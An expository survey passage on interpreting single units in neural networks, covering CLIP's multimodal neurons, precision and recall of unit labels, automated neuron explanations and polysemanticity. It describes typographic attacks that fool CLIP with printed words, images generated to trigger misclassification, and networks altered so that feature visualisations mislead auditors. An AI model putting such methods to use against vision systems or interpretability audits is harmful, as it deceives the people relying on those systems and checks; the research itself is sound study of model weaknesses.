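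Those shares need careful reading because the plot gives each activation level equal space, although levels near zero are vastly more common. The plot shows that a very high activation nearly always means Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump leave the unit near zero, where other images would far outnumber them. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched for photographs of eleven named people giving speeches and compared their activations directly. The negative values exist only before the ReLU, so the unit's output to later layers does not distinguish a rainbow flag from an empty field.

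A unit may also respond to different things at medium and high activations. One region unit responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its highest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responds mostly to people of African descent. The team suggested that a person's apparent ethnicity is weaker evidence of a region than a flag is, but appears in more photographs. Someone who looked only at the top images would have labelled this unit "West African countries" and missed its more common response to people.

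Region units make up about 4 per cent of the layer by a conservative count. They respond to place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and many respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. Every version of CLIP has an Australia unit, but some lack one for the United Kingdom, which sometimes seems to fall under a Europe unit. Dozens of other units respond to emotions. A surprise unit, for example, responds to both shocked faces and the text "OMG!".

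In a sample of 50 units from the layer, the team judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things they could identify, and 6 per cent made no sense to them. The sample was small, and the researchers relied on their own judgement without testing whether the labels predict new activations.

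A model can also recognise things that have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. Yet the researchers found no San Francisco unit, nor a neat combination of units for "California" and "city". CLIP also represents most of the people it recognises with several related units, rather than one unit for each person.

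### Whether "spider" and "Spider-Man" are one concept

The team called a unit polysemantic only if it responds to several unrelated things. Unit 244 doesn't meet that definition because its spiders and superhero are related, though some people would count them as two concepts. The team's standard example of a polysemantic unit is one in an older image classifier that responds to cars and to cats' heads. Feature visualisation produced complete cat heads with whiskers as well as chrome car bodies, which ruled out the possibility that the unit was detecting a single shape shared by cat eyes and headlights.

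Spiders and Spider-Man are related in both name and imagery, but the relation could still be superficial. CLIP has units that the team called conjoined, whose concepts seem to share only spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. If unit 244 were of this type, the letters s-p-i-d-e-r would be the only link between its responses to arachnids and its responses to comic books.

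The unit's response to Peter Parker and to villains from the comics suggests a different reading. Neither has much to do with the animal, so "spiders" is too narrow a label, whereas "Spider-Man and things associated with him" covers everything in the list. Goh and colleagues preferred to think of their units as topics of this kind. If the unit represents such a topic, real spiders should activate it less than Spider-Man does, as Pence activates the Trump unit less than Trump does. Real spiders should also activate it less when nothing else in the picture suggests comics. A plot over the unit's whole range could test this, but the team made such plots only for the Trump, mental illness and Ghana units.

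Similarly, in the recordings from patients, one cell responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which looks somewhat like it. The patient mistook the temple for the Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted the two as one landmark. They could settle the number of concepts by asking the patient. Researchers can't check CLIP this way, so the number depends on how finely they divide concepts. Even if the topic reading is right, "one meaning" is therefore a weaker claim for unit 244 than it would be for a unit that responded only to the hero.

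### Combining units

Goh and colleagues studied how units work together by training a linear classifier on the layer's activations to sort ImageNet photographs into classes, with nearly all of its weights forced to zero. Each class used only three units on average. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 56.4 per cent of the images, which is poor by current standards but about a hundred times better than guessing among a thousand classes. One unit for birds counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and jays, and one for stringed instruments counted as evidence for violins, cellos and banjos.

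The researchers trained this classifier themselves, so it shows that a few units carry enough information to distinguish many classes, but not that CLIP uses those units in this way. For CLIP's own matching of pictures to text, they simplified the last steps of the model to

score = xᵀ_img W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

Here x_img lists the layer's activations, x_text is the encoded sentence, and W is a fixed matrix. W x_text gives each image unit a weight for that sentence. "I feel jealous" gave high weights to units for success and grumpiness, and "I feel bored" to units for relaxation and grumpiness. The formula leaves out some of the model's steps, so the team checked it by intervention. When they raised the activation of the unit with the highest weight while the model processed a blank image, the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that activating the unit is enough to raise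 the score, but not that the unit is necessary.

### Written words that override the picture

If the same unit responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else might make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on household objects to test this, and the labels often changed CLIP's classification. Given a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it eight times, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat".

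To measure the effect, they printed a word at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, which had been right on 74.2 per cent of them before they added the text. An attempt succeeded if the target class became the most likely one, not counting photographs the classifier had already assigned to that class.

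| Printed text | Target class | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most effective text reached 97 per cent. For judging individual units, how the researchers chose the words matters more than the success rates. They found "shark" by trying out short class names, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by searching for units that respond to particular text. A unit active for piggy banks, for instance, was also active for "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The class names alone give no reason to expect that "$$$" would make the model label a dog as a piggy bank, so the researchers successfully predicted a change in the model's behaviour from a unit's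 responses.

The experiment does not isolate the finance unit's contribution, because printed text changes the activations of many units at once. Removing that unit and repeating the test would isolate it. CLIP may still have detected the object when it gave a wrong answer. A picture of an apple with an "iPod" label on it contains both an apple and a word, but the classifier can return only one class.

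In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) examined whether written words can be separated from visual concepts in CLIP's image encoding. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), they showed that the two are separable but did not locate the units responsible. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues (2025) printed a wrong class name on each photograph and trained linear classifiers to recover it from successive layers. At the last layer, the classifiers recovered the word with over 99 per cent accuracy in every model tested. Attention layers consistently added to the information that the classifiers could read.

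Researchers have therefore begun to look for the cause in attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, rather than in single units. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, summarises work that traces the errors caused by misleading text to specialised heads late in the encoder. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average when a photograph contained such text. Much of this later work concerns transformer versions of CLIP, whereas Goh and colleagues studied convolutional ones, so the relative importance of heads and units could depend on the design.

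### Troubling associations

Some of these units also reflect prejudices in the training data. Goh and colleagues found a unit that responds to the written words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim", and another that links illegal immigration to Latin America. OpenAI reported a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compared it with earlier photo-tagging failures that the company considers unacceptable.

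An association found in one unit might not hold across the whole layer, so the team compared the entire layer's activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. Among words that do not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. The association is therefore a property of the layer and would probably remain if that unit were removed.

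A unit's response to a concept doesn't show how the unit affects CLIP's decisions. The researchers noted that a unit for hateful content might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. But they also found that some ordinary sentences put high weights on sensitive units, and these weights feed into the score CLIP gives to a picture and a sentence. "I feel pressured" put weight on a unit for Asian culture, and "I feel confident" put weight on one for overweight people.

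### Units that turn images into words

Since CLIP learns from pictures and captions together, units that respond to both might be a product of that training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system that connects BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained without images. Only the linear map between them was trained on pictures with captions. The map converts each of an image's 196 patches into a vector that GPT-J can process like a word, and GPT-J then writes a caption.

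The linear map might have done all the translation, by turning a patch of horse into something close to the word "horse". To find out, the researchers looked up the words nearest to the converted patches. These words matched the image no better than the words nearest to random vectors did, so the translation must happen inside GPT-J. To find the units involved, they gave every feed-forward unit a score for its contribution to a word c in the caption:

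g = Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

Z is the unit's activation and y_c is the model's score for the word. The product is a rough estimate of how much y_c would fall if Z were set to zero.

For each image, researchers took the 100 highest-scoring units and used each unit's output weights to find the ten words it promotes most. About half of these units produced mainly recognisable English words. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, is active on image patches that show horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". On an automatic measure of how well words fit an image, the units' words scored 23.4, compared with 23.6 for GPT-J's captions and 21.7 for the same word lists paired with the wrong images.

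"Multimodal" means different things for the CLIP and GPT-J units. Unit 244 in CLIP responds to pictures of things and pictures of words, so both are inputs. Unit 2019 in GPT-J responds to an image and makes the model more likely to output a particular word. Among the six claims about units, the CLIP finding mainly concerns the one about responding to a concept, while the GPT-J finding also concerns the one about a unit's effect on the output.

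Schwettmann and colleagues then ablated units in order of their scores. Removing the first 6,400, about 1.4 per cent of the model's feed-forward units, lowered the probability of the caption word by 80 per cent on average. Removing 6,400 random units from the same layers had hardly any effect. The comparison somewhat favours the scored units, because the score was designed to find units whose removal matters. A small fraction of the units therefore accounts for most of the effect, but 6,400 is still a large group, and the result does not show what removing unit 2019 alone would do.

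### Tracing a unit's effect through later layers

Gandelsman and colleagues returned to CLIP, this time to a transformer version, and asked what its feed-forward units contribute to the image vector at the end. They distinguished three ways of measuring this:

- The direct effect is what a unit adds to the output without passing through any later layer. In CLIP it is negligible.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the output after ablating the unit. It can understate the unit's role, because many units encode the same concept and later parts of the model make up for the loss.
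- The second-order effect is what reaches the output from the unit by way of later attention heads alone. It leaves out everything that other units do in response.

The second-order effect is the one they used. In their notation, slightly simplified, the effect of a unit on image I is

φ(I) = Σ p_i(I) · a_i,h(I) · P W_h w

with the sum taken over all image patches i and all later attention heads h. The unit's activation on a patch is p_i, and a_i,h is the attention that head h pays to that patch. The vector w holds the unit's output weights, W_h is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads, and P converts the result into the space that images and texts share. Only the first two factors depend on the image.

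Replacing the second-order effects of all the units in layer 9 with their averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Ordinary mean ablation of the same units left it at 52.3 per cent, which is consistent with the rest of the model compensating. Each unit's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images and lay roughly along a single direction in the space shared by images and text. The researchers could therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of a few texts.

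The descriptions were often mixed. Unit 2914 pointed towards stretch limousines, pinstriped suits, yachts and convertibles, which one might group under "luxury", much as one might group Spider-Man with his associates. But it also pointed towards the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Reproducing the original accuracy took about 128 texts per unit. A unit can thus be highly selective, mattering for very few images, and still have several meanings, because those images are of different kinds.

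Gandelsman and colleagues used the mixtures to fool the model. If units that favour "deer" over "dog" also point towards some unrelated objects, the model might classify a picture of a dog among those objects as a deer. They used an image generator to make such pictures and discarded any that contained the wrong animal or lacked the right one. Of 100 dog pictures, the model classified 22.7 on average as deer, compared with 0.3 when they chose the objects using random units. For four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5 and 8 per cent. The descriptions therefore capture real confusions in the model, though most are weak.

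### Recent vision-language models

Current vision-language models usually feed the output of an image encoder into a large language model and train the combination further. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) surveyed all 352,256 feed-forward units of the language model in one such system, LLaVA 1.5. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the system and kept the 50 examples that activated each unit most. They counted an example as multimodal if the unit was highly active on more than four image patches and more than two text tokens.

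By this standard, 5.5 per cent of the units were clearly multimodal, meaning that more than 80 per cent of their examples qualified. Another 5.4 per cent were clearly visual, 14.2 per cent were clearly textual, and 5.7 per cent had low activations on both. The remaining 69 per cent had no clear type. Multimodal units were most common in the late layers, and visual and textual units in the early and middle layers.

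The criterion counts active patches and tokens without checking that they concern the same thing. Xu and colleagues inspected the units and found that the patches and tokens usually did, as with a unit active on both pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnut". Automatic explanations of the units were much less convincing. Activations predicted from written explanations of multimodal units had a correlation of only 0.235 with the real ones, which accounts for less than 6 per cent of their variation. The method may be partly responsible, since it could predict only "on" or "off" for image patches.

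Other researchers look for shared concepts in the features that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, extracts from a layer's activations. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses the gap in the counting criterion by deriving one description of a feature from image patches and another from text, then comparing their meanings before calling the feature multimodal. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that, in the models it examines, image and text vectors occupy separate regions, and pairs of features, one for each kind of input, respond to related content. A model could therefore connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog" without any single component that responds to both. The findings on unit 244 are consistent with this, because its "text" consists of words inside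 a picture.

Recent studies also test whether the model relies on the units they identify. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) ranks units in LLaVA 1.5 and a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, by their causal effect on four tasks and takes the top 1 per cent for each. Most of these units are critical for only one task, but removing the most important group of shared units consistently does more damage than removing a random group of the same size. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) extends the search to models that process sound. It criticises an earlier study of speech models for measuring only the overlap between the units that represent a language in speech and those that represent it in writing, without testing whether the model depends on them.

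## How well a label predicts a unit

A good label lets someone who has never seen a unit's activations predict them. The prediction can fail in two ways: the unit may stay inactive on inputs that show the concept, or it may be active on inputs that do not. Two standard measures count these errors:

precision = (inputs that activate the unit and show the concept) / (all inputs that activate the unit)

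recall = (inputs that activate the unit and show the concept) / (all inputs that show the concept)

Both depend on how high an activation must be to count as active. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show an umbrella, and names a unit "umbrellas" after looking at the 50 photographs that activate it most. The counts below are invented.

| What counts as active | Photographs | Of these, with umbrellas | Precision | Recall |
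|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 highest activations | 50 | 48 | 96% | 24% |
| The 400 highest activations | 400 | 110 | 28% | 55% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 75% |

The researcher has seen only the first row. Recall is unavoidably low there because 50 photographs can include at most a quarter of the 200 that contain umbrellas. The problem is in the other rows, where recall rises only as precision collapses, until nine out of ten photographs that activate the unit contain no umbrella.

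The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and it is low if either is low. The F1 scores here are 0.38, 0.37 and 0.18. These definitions treat the unit as a detector of the concept. Some researchers instead treat the label as a predictor of the unit, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

### Supposed object detectors

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in real units. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity on about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

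For unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 of the top 60 images were monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent. Recall at that threshold was just under 5 per cent, but even a perfect monarch detector could do little better, because the top 60 can include at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs in the photographs. The unit's activations for all the monarchs are more informative, since they covered its whole range and were exactly zero for 72 of them.

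A fairer test measures the percentage of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside the class. A perfect detector would score 100 per cent. The best score for any unit was 8 per cent, for another monarch unit with a precision of 97 per cent on its top 60 images. That unit also did very well on the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average activation for one class with its average for the others, even though at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch images did.

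Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates a class from everything else, by maximising

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. Unit 1199 reached 0.82, which sounds good, but they report that over 99 per cent of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. Much of this is due to rarity, as with the imagined lighthouse unit: only one photograph in about 580 was a monarch. Whether that makes the label bad depends on its use. It is fine for guessing which of two photographs, one of them a monarch, activates the unit more, and nearly useless for guessing what is in a photograph that activates it.

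The group then examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. None met the 75 per cent criterion. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Network Dissection counts marked pixels, whereas ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a photograph of something else would count as an error.

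Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They think units like 1199 respond to some unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were, say, a pattern of orange and black, their evidence would count against the label "monarch butterfly" but not against the unit's interpretability.

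### One unit and four collections of text

A unit's top examples also depend on which texts the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied Google's language model BERT using sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 of the final layer was most active for those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these three collections would have found a convincing label that had nothing in common with the other two.

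Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-example sets for single units, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences, which shows how readily people see themes. Single units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

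Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space, and to annotators imagining patterns. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different place for each collection. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a common theme, even if the direction does not encode that theme.

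Some units were consistently related to particular words. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. Within a single collection, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than would be expected by chance in all four.

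These units are coordinates of the vector that BERT outputs for a sentence, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer. No elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes them from other directions, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random ones. The finding that they did equally well does not carry over to feed-forward units, but the advice to test a label on several collections still applies, because any unit's top examples can share an accidental theme. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which promote one particular next word are less prone to this illusion, and draws its examples from a mixture of text collections to guard against it. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a unit whose highest activations all come from one kind of text.

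### Generated images and human predictions

Feature visualisation does not depend on a collection of images, because it generates an image for the unit. But the generated image might activate the unit in a way that no photograph does. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an extreme case, in which someone with access to a network alters it so that its visualisations show unrelated pictures while it processes photographs almost exactly as before. In one altered network, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An outside auditor who did not train the network therefore cannot safely rely on visualisations as evidence.

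Few networks will have been tampered with, so their test of an ordinary one matters more. They used output units of GoogLeNet, whose correct labels are known. For each unit, they compared the activations that its visualisation produces in earlier layers with those that photographs of its class produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a generated cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as little as the activations for photographs of aeroplanes do. The similarity rose in the last third.

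They also proved that feature visualisation cannot be guaranteed to work on a unit if nothing else is known about it. At best, the method finds the inputs where a function is highest and lowest. For almost any function, there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently in between, so the extremes are not enough to predict whether a new input will produce a value nearer the maximum or the minimum. This holds even if the function is known to be a neural network. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so visualisations might still help with most units in practice.

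Researchers can measure how much example images help people understand a unit by asking them to predict its activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

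People shown photographs as examples were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Visualisations helped less than photographs. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images, but neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. Units in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest design tested.

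The 80 per cent came from the easiest version of the task, where the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were visualisations. People did not reliably predict the same units well in both versions.

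Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no second group at the top. This suggests that the harder photographs did not belong to a separate kind of response that the examples were never meant to illustrate. Participants never saw a written label, so the experiment tests the examples from which people usually derive labels. These examples evidently convey what a unit responds to most strongly, but not much about its weaker responses.

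### Curve detectors

Some labels have held up under much closer examination. Several units in an early part of GoogLeNet respond to curved lines, each most strongly at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) put the "curve" label through several tests, each of which it could have failed independently of the others.

Researchers drew artificial curves and measured how each unit's activation changed as the curve turned, producing what neuroscientists call a tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the same method on units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Because the researcher draws the stimuli, only the orientation changes from one to the next, which rules out the accidental themes that misled people about BERT.

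The team also hand-sorted natural images from across the range of activations, much as Goh and colleagues later did for the Trump unit in CLIP. Images with weak activations tended to contain edges and angles. The team considers these weak activations a natural by-product of how the network detects curves, and concludes that any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), worked out from the network's weights how it computes these responses. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the same principles. Its units responded to artificial curves much as the originals did, over a range of radii and orientations. A wrong account of the units would probably not have produced a working copy.

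The team had also said that the curve units together cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) (InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet) used the same kind of artificial curves and found gaps between the orientations that the units respond to most strongly. It also found curve features from a sparse autoencoder that fill these gaps. So the units alone don't cover every orientation, though their individual labels still hold.

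Curves are unusually easy to test because an experimenter can draw one at any angle and size and know exactly how a curve detector should respond. This method doesn't work for a concept such as "associated with Spider-Man", which can't be varied in measured steps. It also took a team months to study a handful of units in one layer, so other researchers looked for a less laborious test that would apply to any unit.

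### Labels written by a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed both the labelling and the testing to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The units came from the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a much older model. For each one:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the unit's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
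2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

With aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the predicted one, ā and s̄ for their averages, and σ for their standard deviations over n tokens, the score is

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (n σₐ σₛ)

The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the unit's variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.5 means they account for a quarter of it.

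OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 units and acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its explanations after generating possible counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Units were also easier to explain in models trained with different activation functions, so GPT-4's limitations did not fully account for the low scores.

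Even the high scores turned out to be generous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read each explanation as a claim that the unit is active on all the text that refers to a concept, and on no other text. They looked at the top 0.6 per cent of units by GPT-4's own scores, a group of about 1,800. When an explanation implied that a unit would be active, Huang and colleagues found that it was active 64 per cent of the time. (They call this precision, because they treat the explanation as the predictor. In the umbrella example it would be recall.)

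Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. If a unit carries a concept through the model's computation, changing the unit's activation should change how the model handles that concept. They found little or no such effect, even for the explanations with the highest scores. This failure is separate from the prediction errors, and Bills and colleagues' score does not measure it.

### Scores that miss bad labels

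Part of the gap between these two assessments comes from how Bills and colleagues chose the text for scoring. They mixed random passages with ones that strongly activate the unit, which saves money but favours labels that are too broad.

Suppose a unit is active only on dogs, and that 100 of 10,000 photographs show dogs and 400 show other animals. The label "animals" wrongly predicts activity for four-fifths of the photographs it applies to, and its correlation with the unit over the whole collection is 0.44. If the label is scored instead on the 25 photographs with the highest activations and 25 random ones, the first group contains only dogs and the second will contain about one other animal. The label is then right for about 49 of the 50, and the correlation is 0.96. The correct label, "dogs", would have a correlation of 1 in both cases, but the two labels are hard to tell apart on the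 smaller sample.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 such measures for this kind of weakness. They took the correct concept for a unit and damaged its labels, either by deleting a random half or by adding as many wrong ones at random. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They also tested whether each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose concepts are known, mostly output units. In the last column of the table, 1 is perfect and guessing would score close to 0.

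| Measure | Units where the score fell after deleting labels | Units where the score fell after adding labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Share of top inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |

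Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation over all inputs, intersection over union, F1, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises both errors over every threshold. Most failures occur when a concept is rare. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, a measure that rewards correct predictions of inactivity will be high for almost any label.

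Network Dissection's overlap score does well on the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. The common practice of showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label fits does badly, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the label also applies to other images in the collection. For example, "animals" fits a dog unit's top images as well as "dogs" does. Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as a minimum requirement. A measure that passes can expose a bad label, but a unit's best available label may still score poorly on it, as most did in Network Dissection.

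### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit responds to several things, any single short label for it will either have low precision or be very general. Automatic systems still gave each unit a single label. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, which used language models to write such labels for the units of Llama 3.1 8B.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a unit as many descriptions as its top examples seem to need. One language model writes broad explanations of the passages that activate the unit most. Another splits these into single conditions, such as "active on the # sign in code comments". An algorithm groups conditions with nearly the same meaning, and a final model rewrites one description from each group up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict activations on text held back for testing.

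They applied this to four layers in each of three models. The average unit received between 2.2 and 5.5 descriptions, depending on the layer. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Even at 0.66, the descriptions account for less than half of the variation in activation.

Liu and colleagues' figures cover the 200 most frequently active units in each layer, which may well respond to more things than a typical unit does. They define the score as a test of a description on strongly activating text from its own group, so it does not show whether the descriptions together predict the unit on ordinary text. They compare their system numerically with a version that lacks the rewriting step, but compare it with Transluce's method only by setting a few descriptions side by side.

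One of those examples is unit 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. According to the description from Transluce's method, the unit responds to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town, so each description is a special case of the next, and the three could be guesses at how broad a single meaning is. The number of descriptions that a system writes is therefore not a count of the unit's meanings. Choosing among these three would require the test that the curve researchers used, applied to town names of each kind.

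## Units with several meanings

The three descriptions of the Rolla unit could all be versions of one meaning, but other units respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cars and cats' heads, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). According to the explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?*, it also responds to cats' legs. *Zoom In* held that researchers can still describe each case in which such a unit is active and reason to some extent about its connections, but called these units a major challenge.

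*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues described units that respond to many types of feature. Neuroscientists usually call this property mixed selectivity.

### Three different claims

People often treat such units as proof that a network has squeezed more concepts into a layer than the layer has units. That runs together three claims:

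- Polysemanticity: one unit responds to several unrelated things.
- Distribution: the network represents one feature by a combination of several units.
- Superposition: a layer represents more features than it has units.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a researcher can demonstrate polysemanticity by studying one unit and distribution by studying one feature. Superposition is a property of the whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than units. Four small arrangements show that none of the three guarantees another. The numbers in brackets are the activations of two units when a feature is fully present.

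| Arrangement | Polysemanticity | Distribution | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units: cars at (0.8, 0.6), cats at (0.6, 0.8) | yes | yes | no |
| Three units, each active for dogs and nothing else | no | yes | no |
| 100 units, each for one feature of Python code and one of romance novels | yes | no | yes |
| Two units: knives at (1, 0), forks at (0, 1), spoons at (0.71, 0.71) | no | yes | yes |

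In the first row, both units respond to cats and to cars, but the layer has enough units to represent both features separately. If the two activations are a and b, a later layer can compute the strength of the car feature as (0.8a − 0.6b)/0.28. This result is exact even when a cat is also present.

In the Python example, which comes from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could use the rest of the text to tell which of the unit's two features is present, since programs and romance novels rarely appear together. The researchers concede that this extra information might count as part of each feature's representation, which would make the features distributed.

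Gurnee and colleagues also hold that superposition necessarily implies polysemantic units because, by the pigeonhole principle, some unit must serve at least two features if features outnumber units. But those features may be related, as with the cutlery in the last row. Gurnee and colleagues call a unit for knives, forks and spoons "faceted" and reserve "polysemantic" for unrelated things. In a layer with tens of thousands of features, it would be surprising if every shared unit had only related features, so superposition is a good reason to expect polysemantic units. Researchers usually want to make the reverse inference, from polysemantic units to superposition, and the cars and cats show that it fails.

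### How many units a concept needs

To test for distribution, a researcher can pick a concept and compare the best single unit with the best combination. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this with the labelled images from Network Dissection, mostly on AlexNet. For each concept, they found the unit with the highest overlap score on a set of training images. They also trained a weight wₖ for every unit k in the layer, and counted a position in the image as part of the concept if

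σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ]) > ½

Aₖ is the unit's activation at that position, and Tₖ is the unit's threshold from Network Dissection. The bracket equals 1 if the activation is above Tₖ and 0 otherwise, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

On new images, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 92 per cent of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 76 per cent in the last. Fong and Vedaldi also trained classifiers to decide whether an image contains the concept at all, and the combination matched or beat the best unit for 85 to 90 per cent of concepts in each layer. Its failures were mostly due to a lack of data. Of the 133 concepts for which the classifier in the last layer did worse than the best unit, 103 had at most 20 training examples.

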